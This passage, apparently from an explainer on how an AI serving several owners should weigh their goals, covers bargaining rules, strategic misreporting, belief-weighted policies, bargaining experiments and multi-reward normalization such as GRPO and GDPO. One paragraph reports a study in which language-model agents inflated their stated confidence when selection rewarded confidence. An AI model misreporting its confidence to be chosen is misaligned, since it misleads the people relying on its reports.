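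Kıbrıs extends the result to more owners under an extra condition on their preferences, but warns that lying can also lead to outcomes that aren't Pareto-optimal. When the owners' rankings are private, no report is best regardless of what the others report, so the owners may not find the good equilibrium.

### When owners don't know what the others want

Under variance normalization, B can still gain by misreporting if it knows A's utility. If B claims to need 99%, its reported utility has a tiny variance, so the rule scales it up enormously and B gets 99%. But B would get nothing by claiming to need 75%, because that report has a much larger variance and the total is higher if A gets everything. B therefore has to know what A has reported before it can lie safely.

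Armstrong mentions a result by Cotton-Barratt that variance normalization resists lying, in a certain sense, when a party doesn't know the others' utilities. Armstrong admits not fully understanding the result, but the equal-say argument for variance suggests an explanation. If an owner with a small weight lies, its chance of reversing the ranking of two options is proportional to the utility gap it reports between them, but it gains only the true gap. Its expected benefit is therefore proportional to the covariance between its reported and true utilities. Among all reports with the same variance, the honest one has the highest covariance with the true utilities.

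Under range normalization, the same owner does best by reporting 1 for every option better than its average and 0 for all the others. If B were a small member of a large consortium and its utilities were spread as they are over the splits, it would claim to need 4/9 of the capacity. This would raise its expected benefit by 78% over honest reporting, whereas under variance normalization the same claim would lower it by 16%. But two companies that have negotiated for months will know a lot about each other, so variance normalization is a more useful defence for a large consortium than for A and B.

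### Letting the other owner call the bluff

If the owners know each other's utilities well, an arbiter can use their knowledge. The negotiation procedure that Peitler designed for the relative utilitarian bargaining solution does this, so the arbiter doesn't need to know anyone's utility. With two owners it works like this:

1. Each owner proposes an outcome, along with a number for each owner between 0 and 1. The number is a claim about how good the outcome is for that owner, on a scale from its fallback to its best case.
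2. If the proposals are identical, the AI adopts the outcome.
3. If they differ, the proposal with the higher total of claimed numbers goes to a vote. If the totals are equal, there is no deal.
4. The owner who opposed the proposal votes first. If both accept, the AI adopts it. An owner who rejects it may choose any outcome at all, with a probability equal to the number claimed for that owner. Otherwise there is no deal.

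Rejecting a proposal is therefore worth exactly the number claimed for the owner who rejects it. Suppose A proposes to take 75% of the capacity and claims 0.75 for itself and 0.5 for B. Both numbers are true, and they add up to 1.25. B would like 99%. It can't claim more than 1 for itself, so to beat A's total it must claim more than 0.25 for A. A would then prefer a greater than 25% chance of getting the whole machine to a guaranteed 1% of it, so A rejects the proposal and B gets nothing.

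If both companies propose an even split with honest numbers, the total is 1.207. A can do better by proposing to take 75% while claiming slightly less than the truth, say 0.74 and 0.49. These add up to 1.23, and both companies prefer accepting the proposal to rejecting it. With more than two owners, an equilibrium never has three or more different proposals, because someone could always bid higher.

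Hervé Moulin published a related game for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in 1984. With two owners, it works as an auction in which each bids a probability and the higher bidder proposes an outcome. If the other owner rejects the proposal, that owner gets to choose any outcome with probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise there is no deal. For example, if A wins with a bid of 0.5, it must offer B a utility of 0.5, which leaves A with 75% of the capacity. B would rather bid 0.55, give A 55% of the capacity, and keep a utility of 0.67. The bidding stops at 0.618, where it no longer matters who proposes. Peitler notes that Moulin's game works for convex feasible sets, while Peitler's also allows indivisible options.

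Both games can fail badly if the owners misjudge each other. If A honestly believes that a quarter of the machine is worth 0.55 to B, its proposal totals 1.30 and goes to a vote. B rejects it, because a 55% chance of everything is better than the 0.5 it would get, and A ends up with nothing. The owners must also be willing to let a random draw end the deal for good. If they expect to renegotiate afterwards, rejecting a proposal is worth more than the number claimed.

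### Learning preferences from choices

The AI could ignore what owners say about their utilities and infer those utilities from their choices. Developers do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of outputs and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. But people who know how their choices will be used can choose strategically. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes alignment with several parties as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules that still work when participants act in their own interest.

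Standard RLHF can combine people's comparisons much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators can then have a reason to misreport their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a person gains by misreporting to a method that maximizes the sum of inferred utilities. One person cares only about the first of two features, and another only about the second. Output *a* scores ½ on both features, while output *b* scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both people choose honestly, the totals are 1 for *a* and ¾ for *b*, so *a* wins. If the first person chooses as though they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, the total for *a* falls to ½ and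 *b* wins. The first person's true utility rises from ½ to ¾.

One liar can do far more damage than this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k people, any method under which nobody can ever gain by lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case.

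Their own method leaves a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each person cares about every feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. If a person's report is already above or below the median, making it more extreme doesn't move the median. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, and if the number of people also grows, the policy approaches the best one. These guarantees require that the AI can adjust each feature independently. The method offers little to A and B because the median of two numbers is their midpoint, which either company can move by exaggerating.

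Another approach is to give more weight to people who have been right before. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that under a rule of this kind, people who report on matters such as traffic do best by reporting honestly. The platform can later check their reports against road sensors. No sensor can check how much B values a quarter of a machine, so the approach works for the owners' factual predictions but not for their goals.

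Payments can discourage misreporting where money is a good measure of what the owners want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work that adapts Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms to training with several reward models. In a VCG mechanism, each participant pays for the loss it causes the others. Suppose the AI can run only one project, and A's is worth $4 million to A while B's is worth $6 million to B. The AI runs B's project and B pays $4 million. If A claimed its project was worth $7 million, it would win but have to pay $6 million for something worth $4 million. But the payment can't simply go to A, because A would then claim $5.9 million to make B pay more, so the money has to leave the partnership, which the owners may not like.

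Owners may also send AI agents to report on their behalf, and these agents can learn to exaggerate without being told to. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same language model to report its confidence under different payoffs. When the system selected the most confident agents, average reported confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the eligible agents moved past the cutoff for selection. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities, based on a scoring rule, reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still moved past the cutoff.

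## Can the agreed weights be fixed once and for all?

Even owners who report their goals honestly can't foresee everything their AI will face. If A and B keep the Nash weight ratio of 1.155 and later double the capacity, all of the new capacity goes to A, because at that ratio extra capacity does more good with A once B has a third of a unit. A new Nash bargain would give B two thirds of a unit.

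| Capacity | Frozen weights: capacity for A and B | Fresh Nash bargain: capacity for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0, 0.33 | 0.22, 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.17, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.67, 0.33 | 1.33, 0.67 |

With frozen weights, B gets a third of a unit in every row, and A takes all the gains and losses. This makes some sense because A doesn't mind risk and B does, so A is in effect insuring B against a shortage. The problem is the number 1.155, which the companies worked out for one unit of capacity without considering that they might have two.

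### One bargain for every situation

Suppose instead that A and B know from the start that they will have either one unit or two, with equal probability. If they wait and then apply Nash's rule to whatever they have, A gets one unit on average and B's average utility is 0.697. If they bargain once, at the start, over plans that cover both cases, Nash's rule gives B half a unit either way, for a utility of 0.707. A gets half a unit or one and a half, so its average is still one.

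B does better under the single bargain and A does no worse, so recomputing is not Pareto-optimal when judged from the start, even though each later bargain is efficient on its own. The single bargain uses a weight ratio of 1.41 in both cases. By Harsanyi's theorem, owners who have the same beliefs can always reach an efficient plan with one set of weights for all the situations it covers.

But in either case, one company will regret the deal, because a fresh bargain would give it 0.67 instead of 0.5. That company is B if there are two units and A if there is one. The plan is therefore worth having only if neither company can reopen it.

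*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris, 2018) uses a consistency condition of this kind to derive the relative utilitarian bargaining solution. As Peitler explains the condition, an arbitrator who doesn't yet know which bargaining problem will arise plans an outcome for each, and the plan's expected utilities must be the solution to the expected problem. Nash's rule fails this condition for A and B, because the separate bargains average (1, 0.697) and the combined one gives (1, 0.707).

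The relative utilitarian solution passes if each owner's best case is the same in every problem that might arise, because the scales then never change. In the example they do change, because doubling the capacity doubles A's best case but raises B's by only 41%. Applying the rule afresh in each case gives A 1.125 and B 0.604 on average. Giving B a fixed 0.364 of a unit, whatever the capacity, would leave B just as well off on average and raise A's average to 1.136.

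A consortium could also fix the rule and use it to calculate new weights for each dispute. Pivato proves in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that, in certain circumstances, relative utilitarianism gives every person a higher expected utility than any other rule whose result doesn't depend on the choice of utility units. Fixing the rule seems better than fixing the weights when the disputes are many, varied and impossible to list in advance.

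### What each design rewards

Business partners commonly agree on shares either before or after they produce anything (Baranski, 2025, *Endogenous claims and collective production*). The timing affects what they are willing to contribute. Suppose A could add a second unit to the shared machine, but doing so would be as bad for A as losing 0.8 of a unit. A should add it if the weights are fixed at 1.155, because A would keep the whole new unit, but not if a new Nash bargain would follow, because A would then keep only two thirds of it.

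B has the opposite incentives. Under the frozen weights, B gains nothing from an expansion, so it won't help pay for one. It also loses nothing if half the existing machine breaks down, so it has little reason to report a fault that only its own engineers have noticed. If the weights are recomputed, B benefits from every unit of capacity.

But recomputing the weights means the owners keep competing over their fallbacks. Before each new bargain, B has a reason to build a small machine of its own, and A has a reason to sabotage it. If the weights are frozen, neither act changes the split after the owners sign, so they compete over fallbacks only before then.

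The owners can't rely completely on frozen weights, because one of them may be able to leave. B gets a utility of 0.577 from its third of a unit. If it could later get 0.7 on its own, it would leave, and A would do better to raise the weight ratio to 1.4 and keep 51% of the machine than to lose the partnership. The owners could agree in advance to keep the weights fixed until one of them can do better by leaving, and then to change them just enough to keep that owner in. B would then gain nothing by building a machine worth 0.5, though it might still try to build one worth more than 0.577.

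If the owners fix the weights, they also need to fix the utility scales, because the ratio 1.155 applies only to utilities measured in the units of x and √(1−x). If B's business changes and it submits a new utility function, the owners need to either convert the new units to the old ones or bargain again. Each new report also gives an owner another chance to misreport its utility.

### A coin toss for one prize

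Suppose the AI can finish only one product in time for a trade fair, either A's or B's. The company whose product is finished gets a utility of 1, and the other gets 0. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select a fair coin toss, which gives each company an expected utility of 0.5.

An AI that maximizes expected utility can't strictly prefer this toss to both of its outcomes, because it values the toss at their average. Peitler concludes that neither bargaining rule is rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

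The proof uses a case with more options. Suppose the company that comes second still gets something, so the AI can reach (1, 0.25), (0.25, 1), or anything worse than one of these for both companies. If the AI can't randomize, both of these points are optimal under Nash's rule. A published extension of Kalai–Smorodinsky to such problems picks (0.25, 0.25), which wastes most of what either company could have had. Once the AI can randomize, both rules select only the even toss between the two points, worth 0.625 to each company. The two points are then no longer optimal under Nash's rule, even though their payoffs are the same as before.

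Many people would say that this counts against expected utility and in favour of the coin. The economist Peter Diamond made this case in 1967 in a criticism of Harsanyi, which Segal illustrates in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* with one kidney and two patients. Each patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. The sum of their utilities is 1 whichever patient gets the kidney, so it is also 1 on average if a coin decides. By Harsanyi's sum, the toss is therefore no better than choosing either patient outright, even though only the toss gives both patients a chance.

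In reply, Peitler argues that fairness means giving everyone equal consideration, which doesn't require equal expected outcomes. For example, the American Arbitration Association asks its arbitrators to resolve cases fairly, yet they decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of them. The coin toss is also symmetric only until the coin lands. Peitler asks readers to imagine a coin tossed in secret, to set aside the comfort of watching a fair procedure.

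This answers part of Diamond's objection. But even a secret toss is worth something to the patient who would otherwise certainly get nothing, and an arbitrator might reasonably care how chances are distributed. Co-owners also have a more practical concern than patients do, because each must be willing to sign.

Dai (2008) argued in a mailing-list post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, that two rational AIs may refuse to merge into another rational AI but agree to merge into an irrational one. Suppose one wants at least 60% of the accessible universe made into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% made into staples. A successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is slight. If both AIs know which goal that is, the AI with the other goal will refuse to merge. They can avoid this by tossing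 a coin that both trust and then building a successor that serves only the winner. This successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and the fairness comes from the agreement to toss the coin.

The owners have to agree on when the tossing stops. If an AI recomputes the bargain at every step, it may never finish either product. Suppose A wins the toss. Until the AI starts work, both products are still possible, so under Nash's rule it has to toss again and again. Critch avoids this by having the AI draw its policy "once and for all" at the start.

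### Why the weights may not be enough

The trade-fair example has a flat frontier, so no pair of weights makes a fair coin toss the only optimal choice. An AI given only the instruction to weight A and B equally may toss a fair coin or always finish A's product. If B's weight is 1% higher than A's, the AI finishes B's product every time.

In Critch's terms, choosing weights means choosing a facet, a flat piece of the frontier. Some points on the facet may leave an owner below its fallback, which is what it could get on its own. If B's fallback is 0.3, for example, an AI with equal weights could still give B nothing.

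Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. Suppose capacity is divisible and each company's utility equals its share s. If the AI uses s − 0.01s² instead, an even split is the only optimal split under equal weights. But the owners would have to set the weights very precisely. Lowering the ratio of B's weight to A's from 1 to 0.996 gives A 60% of the capacity, and lowering it to 0.98 gives A all of it.

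The remedy doesn't work at all for the single prize. Changing the utilities of the two outcomes moves the ends of the line between them, but the line stays straight. So the AI needs the agreed lottery as well as the weights, and it must draw from the lottery only once.

### Weights that follow the evidence

All of this assumes that the owners agree about the facts. If they don't, even the best fixed weights can leave both worse off than they need to be. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal AI must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to everything the AI has since observed. It must also estimate how well an action will serve each owner using that owner's own beliefs, updated on those observations.

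Their example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. They must choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

| Policy | If red: utilities of Alice and Bob | If green: utilities of Alice and Bob | Alice expects | Bob expects |
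|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always halve the cake | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 27 | 27 |

The second policy is an implicit bet on the colour, and Alice and Bob both prefer it. A robot that kept the same weights after seeing the cake couldn't follow it. Whatever the colour, that robot halves the cake if Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds of the total, gives Bob everything if it is below one third, and gives Alice everything if it is above two thirds. At exactly one third, halving ties with giving Bob the whole cake, so the robot could let the colour decide between them, but Alice would still get no more than half.

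The extra factor comes from the owners' expected utilities at the start. Alice's expected utility is her probability of a red cake times her utility from what the robot does in that case, plus the same product for green. Bob's is calculated the same way, with his own probabilities and utilities. When we add the two using their starting weights, each owner's utility after a red cake is multiplied by that owner's weight and probability of red. The robot can choose its action for red separately from its action for green, so if the cake is red, it should maximize the sum of the red terms.

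Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5. If the cake is red, multiplying each weight by the probability that owner gave to red yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Rescaled to add up to one, the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now has a weighted value of 27, halving it has 20, and giving it all to Bob has 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the new weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would halve the cake because their disagreement would be too small to make a bet worth the risk.

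The two companies can gain from a bet in the same way. Suppose A thinks a rival is 60% likely to launch a product this year and B thinks 40%, though the launch won't change how much either company values capacity. A single Nash bargain over all the plans gives a starting weight ratio of 1.069. If the rival launches, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.6 and B gets 13% of the capacity. If it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.6/0.4 and B gets 64%. A expects a utility of 0.667, the same as without the bet, and B expects 0.624 instead of 0.577.

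### Whose expectations are right?

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, or 54 in total. But the bet produces a total of only 30 whatever the colour, while halving the cake produces 40. No single probability of red would make the bet better than halving for both of them. They agree to the bet because they hold incompatible beliefs about the colour, and at least one of them is badly wrong.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved, as Peitler and Schlag recount, that when people's beliefs differ, a group can't in general respect all their unanimous preferences and also maximize expected utility with one set of beliefs. Critch and Russell keep unanimity and let the AI use each owner's beliefs for that owner's goals. Some economists instead weaken the Pareto condition, which requires the group to respect unanimous preferences. An arbiter who thinks that Alice and Bob's agreement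 rests on a mistake has some reason to split the cake evenly.

The effect is much stronger for an AI that runs for a long time. Suppose A assigns a 60% probability to a daily event and B assigns it 50%, and the event happens on 60 of the first 100 days. A's weight relative to B's would grow by a factor of about 7.5. If the companies had started from a ratio of 1.155, B's share of the capacity would fall from a third to 0.6%. At the same rate, A's relative weight would grow more than 1,500-fold in a year.

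B loses this much because it never learns. If B had started by treating every frequency of the event as equally likely, it would have lost about as much in the first 100 days, but the factor after a year would be about 16. An owner with rigid beliefs can lose far more from this kind of AI than one who starts out ignorant but learns.

Critch told Filan that the result isn't a recommendation and that its dynamics could lead to many bad outcomes. An owner with inaccurate beliefs may join because the plan looks good, then lose a little influence at every step. With accurate beliefs, the owner might never have cooperated. Critch sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and also worries that owners who don't share an AI may end up fighting over the technology.

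The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In Critch's experience, discussing such a disagreement for longer always reveals some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. If so, owners who let their AI start settling bets may be betting on a misunderstanding. They should share what they know first, perhaps in exchange for a change in the starting weights, as Critch and Russell suggest.

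### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. It moves on FrozenLake, a standard test grid where an agent has to reach a goal square. They gave the grid two kinds of goal, one for each owner. Owner 1 believes every move works as intended. Owner 2 believes the ice is slippery and each move fails with probability 0.2, sending the agent to a neighbouring square it didn't choose.

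The researchers computed the agent's policy in advance and first ran it on a grid where moves never fail. The agent set off towards owner 2's goal. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards owner 1's goal. The agent turned because owner 1 gave each success a probability of 1 and owner 2 gave it 0.8, so by the theorem, eight successes cut owner 2's relative weight to 0.8⁸, or 17% of its starting value.

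On a slippery grid, the first move failed. Owner 1 had given this a probability of zero, so owner 1's weight dropped to zero and could never recover. If owner 1 had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, the slip would have divided its relative weight by 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

Desai and colleagues then estimated how the losing owner would judge its prospects at each position on the two routes. From each position, they ran 100 simulations in which the losing owner's beliefs were true, and averaged the rewards. Owner 2 would have thought its chance of success was good until the agent turned at the ninth frame, and much lower after that. Owner 1 would have known after the first slip that the agent would never reach its goal.

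The experiment confirms that an agent can carry out the theorem's policy, and shows how suddenly an owner's prospects can collapse. But the setup is very simple, since the agent always knows where it is, each owner has a complete model of the ice, and nobody can interfere once the agent starts.

### Will the loser keep to the deal?

Real owners can usually interfere. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who expects little from the agent's future actions may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell likewise say that bet-settling contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold them once the bets are settled. For example, if the cake turns out to be red, Bob will want to halve it despite the contract.

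A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, doubted that people would sign such a deal, since they often prefer a fairer outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. The reviewer also pointed out that owners may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely.

The rule doesn't stop owners from gaining by lying about their beliefs, although another reviewer thought it did because owners gain influence by providing a model that predicts well. In the cake example, suppose Bob, who is 90% sure of green, claims to be undecided. If the cake is green, his weight is five times Alice's and he gets all of it. If it is red, her weight is only 1.8 times his, which isn't enough to give her the whole cake, so the robot halves it. By his true beliefs, Bob now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27, while Alice expects only 18. Critch lists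 honest reporting of beliefs among the problems still to solve.

The owners can make renegotiation less likely by keeping the bets small. Suppose B could leave the partnership at any time and build a machine worth 0.5 to it. If B lost the full bet on the rival's launch, it would have 13% of the capacity, which is worth only 0.36 to it, so it would leave. A smaller bet could give B 25% after a launch and 46% otherwise, and B would have no reason to leave even if it lost. A would still expect 0.667 and B would expect 0.606, so they would keep more than half of the gain from the full bet.

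## What do experiments with people and trained systems show?

Researchers have tested the bargaining axioms on people since the 1970s. Scale invariance, the axiom that the unit of an owner's utility has no effect on the outcome, does worst in these tests. Developers who train one model on several rewards face the same question about units, though few describe it as bargaining.

### Dividing dollars, chips and lottery tickets

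Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, seated 30 pairs of male students face to face and asked each pair to agree on a division. Students who couldn't agree got only the dollar they were each paid for turning up. Ten pairs divided a dollar. Another ten also divided a dollar, but the first player could keep at most 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second.

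All ten pairs in each group split the dollar evenly. The 60-cent limit works like the licence that caps A's share of the machine. The limit doesn't change the split under Nash's rule, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give the first player only 37.5 cents, so the even splits favour Nash's rule.

Both rules predict that each player will get 30 chips, because doubling the value of one player's chips only changes the unit in which that player's utility is measured. The first player would then earn 60 cents and the second 30. Instead, all ten pairs gave the first player 20 chips and the second 40, so each earned 40 cents.

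A defender of the axiom could reply that money isn't utility, so doubling someone's payments may change more than the unit. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1979 experiment that avoids this problem. The players divided lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise won nothing. Since each player has only two possible results, we can set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and the utility of winning the prize at 1. A player's expected utility is then the chance of winning, whatever the player's attitude to risk, so changing the size of the prize changes only the unit.

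The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. In some groups both players knew both prizes, and in others each knew only their own. The table shows player 1's average lead over player 2, in percentage points of the tickets.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Lead when both prizes are known | Lead when each knows only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
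| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew both prizes gave more tickets to the player with the smaller prize, but not enough to equalize expected winnings, which would have required a lead of 50 points. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly, as scale invariance predicts.

In Roth and Malouf's second experiment, which used chips instead of tickets, scale invariance failed even when players didn't know what each other's chips were worth. In some games player 1 could get up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75, and both knew these limits. Scale invariance predicts 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2, a lead of 37.5. When the players didn't know the value of each other's chips, player 1's average lead was only 2 to 7 chips. They divided the chips about equally because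 both could count them. When they knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much, most agreements fell between equal chips and equal money.

The players liked equality, but most wouldn't reduce one player's chances just to get it. In another game, the only efficient agreement gave player 1 a 60% chance of a prize and player 2 a 30% chance. The pairs could have chosen 30% each, but 17 of 19 took the efficient agreement.

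### Hens in Paris and Tokyo

A newer study, *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), confirms most of this with a wider range of bargains. In it, 210 people in the two cities, nearly all students, played chicken farmers. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, and could chat and exchange offers freely. The 12 situations differed in how many eggs each farmer's hens laid, how heavily the experimenters taxed the eggs, and how many hens each farmer would get without a deal.

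About 86% of the pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens. The most common deal gave both farmers the same amount of money. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted the deals poorly. Navarro and Veszteg still found support for both Nash's independence axiom and the monotonicity axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with. These axioms are incompatible only for rules that ignore units, and the bargainers didn't ignore units.

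Fallbacks also mattered less than either rule predicts. In one situation, the first farmer's hens laid two eggs each and the second's laid one. Without a deal, the first would keep 90 hens and earn 180, while the second would keep 30 and earn 30. Under both rules, the farmers would split the 30 spare hens evenly and earn 210 and 45. Equal earnings would be 100 each, which is 80 less than the first farmer would earn without a deal. Yet 52% of the agreements in this situation left somebody below their fallback.

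But equal division was rare when it would have cost one farmer 62% or more of their fallback. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the farmer with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the other, even though the other's first offer was better than no deal. The bargaining theory in the earlier sections assumes that an owner accepts anything above its fallback, but these farmers often rejected such offers.

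Capacity is the quantity that both A and B can see. If they behaved like these students, they would split it evenly, which implies a weight ratio of B to A of 1.41 instead of Nash's 1.155. It's hard to say whether they would, because a manager who answers to shareholders can't give up 44% of a company's fallback to be fair as easily as students playing for a few euros can. The experiments also don't test risk aversion, the feature that hurts B most under Nash's rule, because lottery tickets remove attitudes to risk from the problem.

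An arbiter who uses Nash's rule therefore discards information that people consider relevant, and should expect the owners to ask why. This doesn't make scale invariance a bad axiom for an arbiter.

### How much do human deals waste?

People dividing a single good only have to hand out all of it to be efficient. They are more likely to miss gains when there are several goods and each person values them differently, as with the machine for training models and the machine for running them. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) studies two collections of human negotiations of this kind. In one, campers divide food, water and firewood. In the other, people who don't know each other's valuations divide books, hats and balls.

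Singh and colleagues trained a model to imitate the human deals and compared the average product of the two sides' gains in its deals with the product at the Nash solution. The average was 67.5% of the Nash product for the books, hats and balls, but only 5.6% for the camping supplies. Singh and colleagues conclude that human negotiators often settle far inside the frontier.

The figures exaggerate the problem. If both sides get 82% of what the Nash solution would give them, the product is only 67% of its maximum. More seriously, the paper treats the frontier in every negotiation as a quarter circle, on which the largest product is 0.5 if both fallbacks are 0. But if two people value all the goods alike, their real frontier is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The largest product on that line is 0.25, so an efficient even split would score 50%.

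The camping result is especially doubtful. Singh and colleagues describe a model whose deals cluster near zero for both sides, yet if the campers divided all the supplies, at least one of them must have got something worthwhile. This suggests a problem with how the paper scales utilities. People may well miss gains when they bargain over several goods, but we can't tell from these numbers how many they miss.

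### When one reward drowns out another

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets a score, called its reward. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

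Developers with several rewards often add them up first and then normalize the sum. Suppose company A's reward has a standard deviation of 10, company B's has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The standard deviation of the sum is √101, or about 10.05. A response that is one standard deviation better than average for A and average for B has an advantage of about 1, while a response that is average for A and one standard deviation better than average for B has an advantage of about 0.1. Dividing the sum by a single number shrinks both contributions by the same factor, so A's reward still has ten times the influence of B's.

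*Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward based on voting among a model's answers with one for the model's certainty. When the researchers added the two before normalizing, the certainty reward dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into computer programs, warns that one reward can dominate in this way even when developers give several rewards substantial weights.

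Both papers fix this by normalizing each reward within the group and then adding the results. This is variance normalization, with the model's current responses to a single prompt as the distribution of options. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) introduced the method for a slightly different reason. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, one of which fails both tests. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or two, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for two.

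Liu and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks:

- Calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO typically ended with higher scores on both.
- Solving mathematics problems within a length limit. GDPO's accuracy on problems from the AIME competition was up to 6.3% higher. Under GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps.
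- Writing code, with rewards for passing tests, staying short and avoiding bugs. GDPO again did better overall.

### Why the remedy may not suit owners

These results are good news for a developer who wants a model to do well on every reward. But owners who agree on weights are agreeing that the AI should be indifferent between outcomes with the same weighted total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that if rewards are added before normalizing, training can't take account of how each reward contributed to the total. The paper treats this as a loss of information, but these owners chose weights so that only the total would matter.

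GDPO can also go badly wrong when the owners' interests conflict. Suppose the AI proposes two splits, giving A 49% and 51% of its capacity. A's utility differs by 0.02 between them and B's by 0.014, in the opposite direction. Normalization makes the two differences equally large, so with equal weights they cancel and the AI learns nothing. The same would happen near any other split, so the AI stays about where it started. If B's weight is slightly higher, every such comparison favors B and the AI drifts towards giving B everything.

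Liu and colleagues say that GDPO preserves a signal in a case much like this one, where three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. This is wrong if the weights are equal, because each response's two normalized rewards add up to zero.

They report that if one goal is much easier than another, the model tends to pursue the easy one whatever the weights are. Their solution is to count the reward for the easy goal only when the reward for the harder one reaches a threshold. If the goals belonged to two different owners, this would replace a weight with a right for the owner of the harder goal to be served first.

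Another option is to fix the scales before training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which trains a model for medical questions, estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation from a large sample of the initial model's responses and then keeps them fixed. This stops the weights from drifting, but makes them depend on which responses the initial model tends to give. With equal weights, A would get 62.5% of the capacity if the initial model proposed every split equally often, and about half if its proposals clustered around an even split.

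A developer could also apply this normalization to weights that already include a correction for scale. Suppose A and B negotiate the Nash ratio of 1.155 on their original scales, and the initial model proposes every split equally often. Normalizing multiplies the ratio by 1.22, to 1.41, and the AI divides the machine evenly instead of giving A two thirds, without anyone having decided on this change.

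Normalizing each owner's rewards separately doesn't equalize influence among three or more owners either. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards raise each other's influence on the total. If two of three owners have identical goals, their shared goal gets twice the weight of the third owner's.

Owners who have agreed on weights would do better to add their weighted rewards before any normalization, on the scales they used in the negotiation. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation is still risky. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that opposed rewards can nearly cancel, which leaves a standard deviation close to zero and turns noise into large advantages. Some developers already subtract the mean but skip the division, which keeps the training signal consistent with the weighted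 sum.

Liu and colleagues tried this version on the tool-calling task. The trained model matched the GDPO-trained one at making correct calls but didn't learn the format reliably. This may be because the correctness reward had a wider range (−3 to 3) than the format reward (0 to 1). Owners who wanted the format to count for more could give it a larger weight.

### Agents with several users

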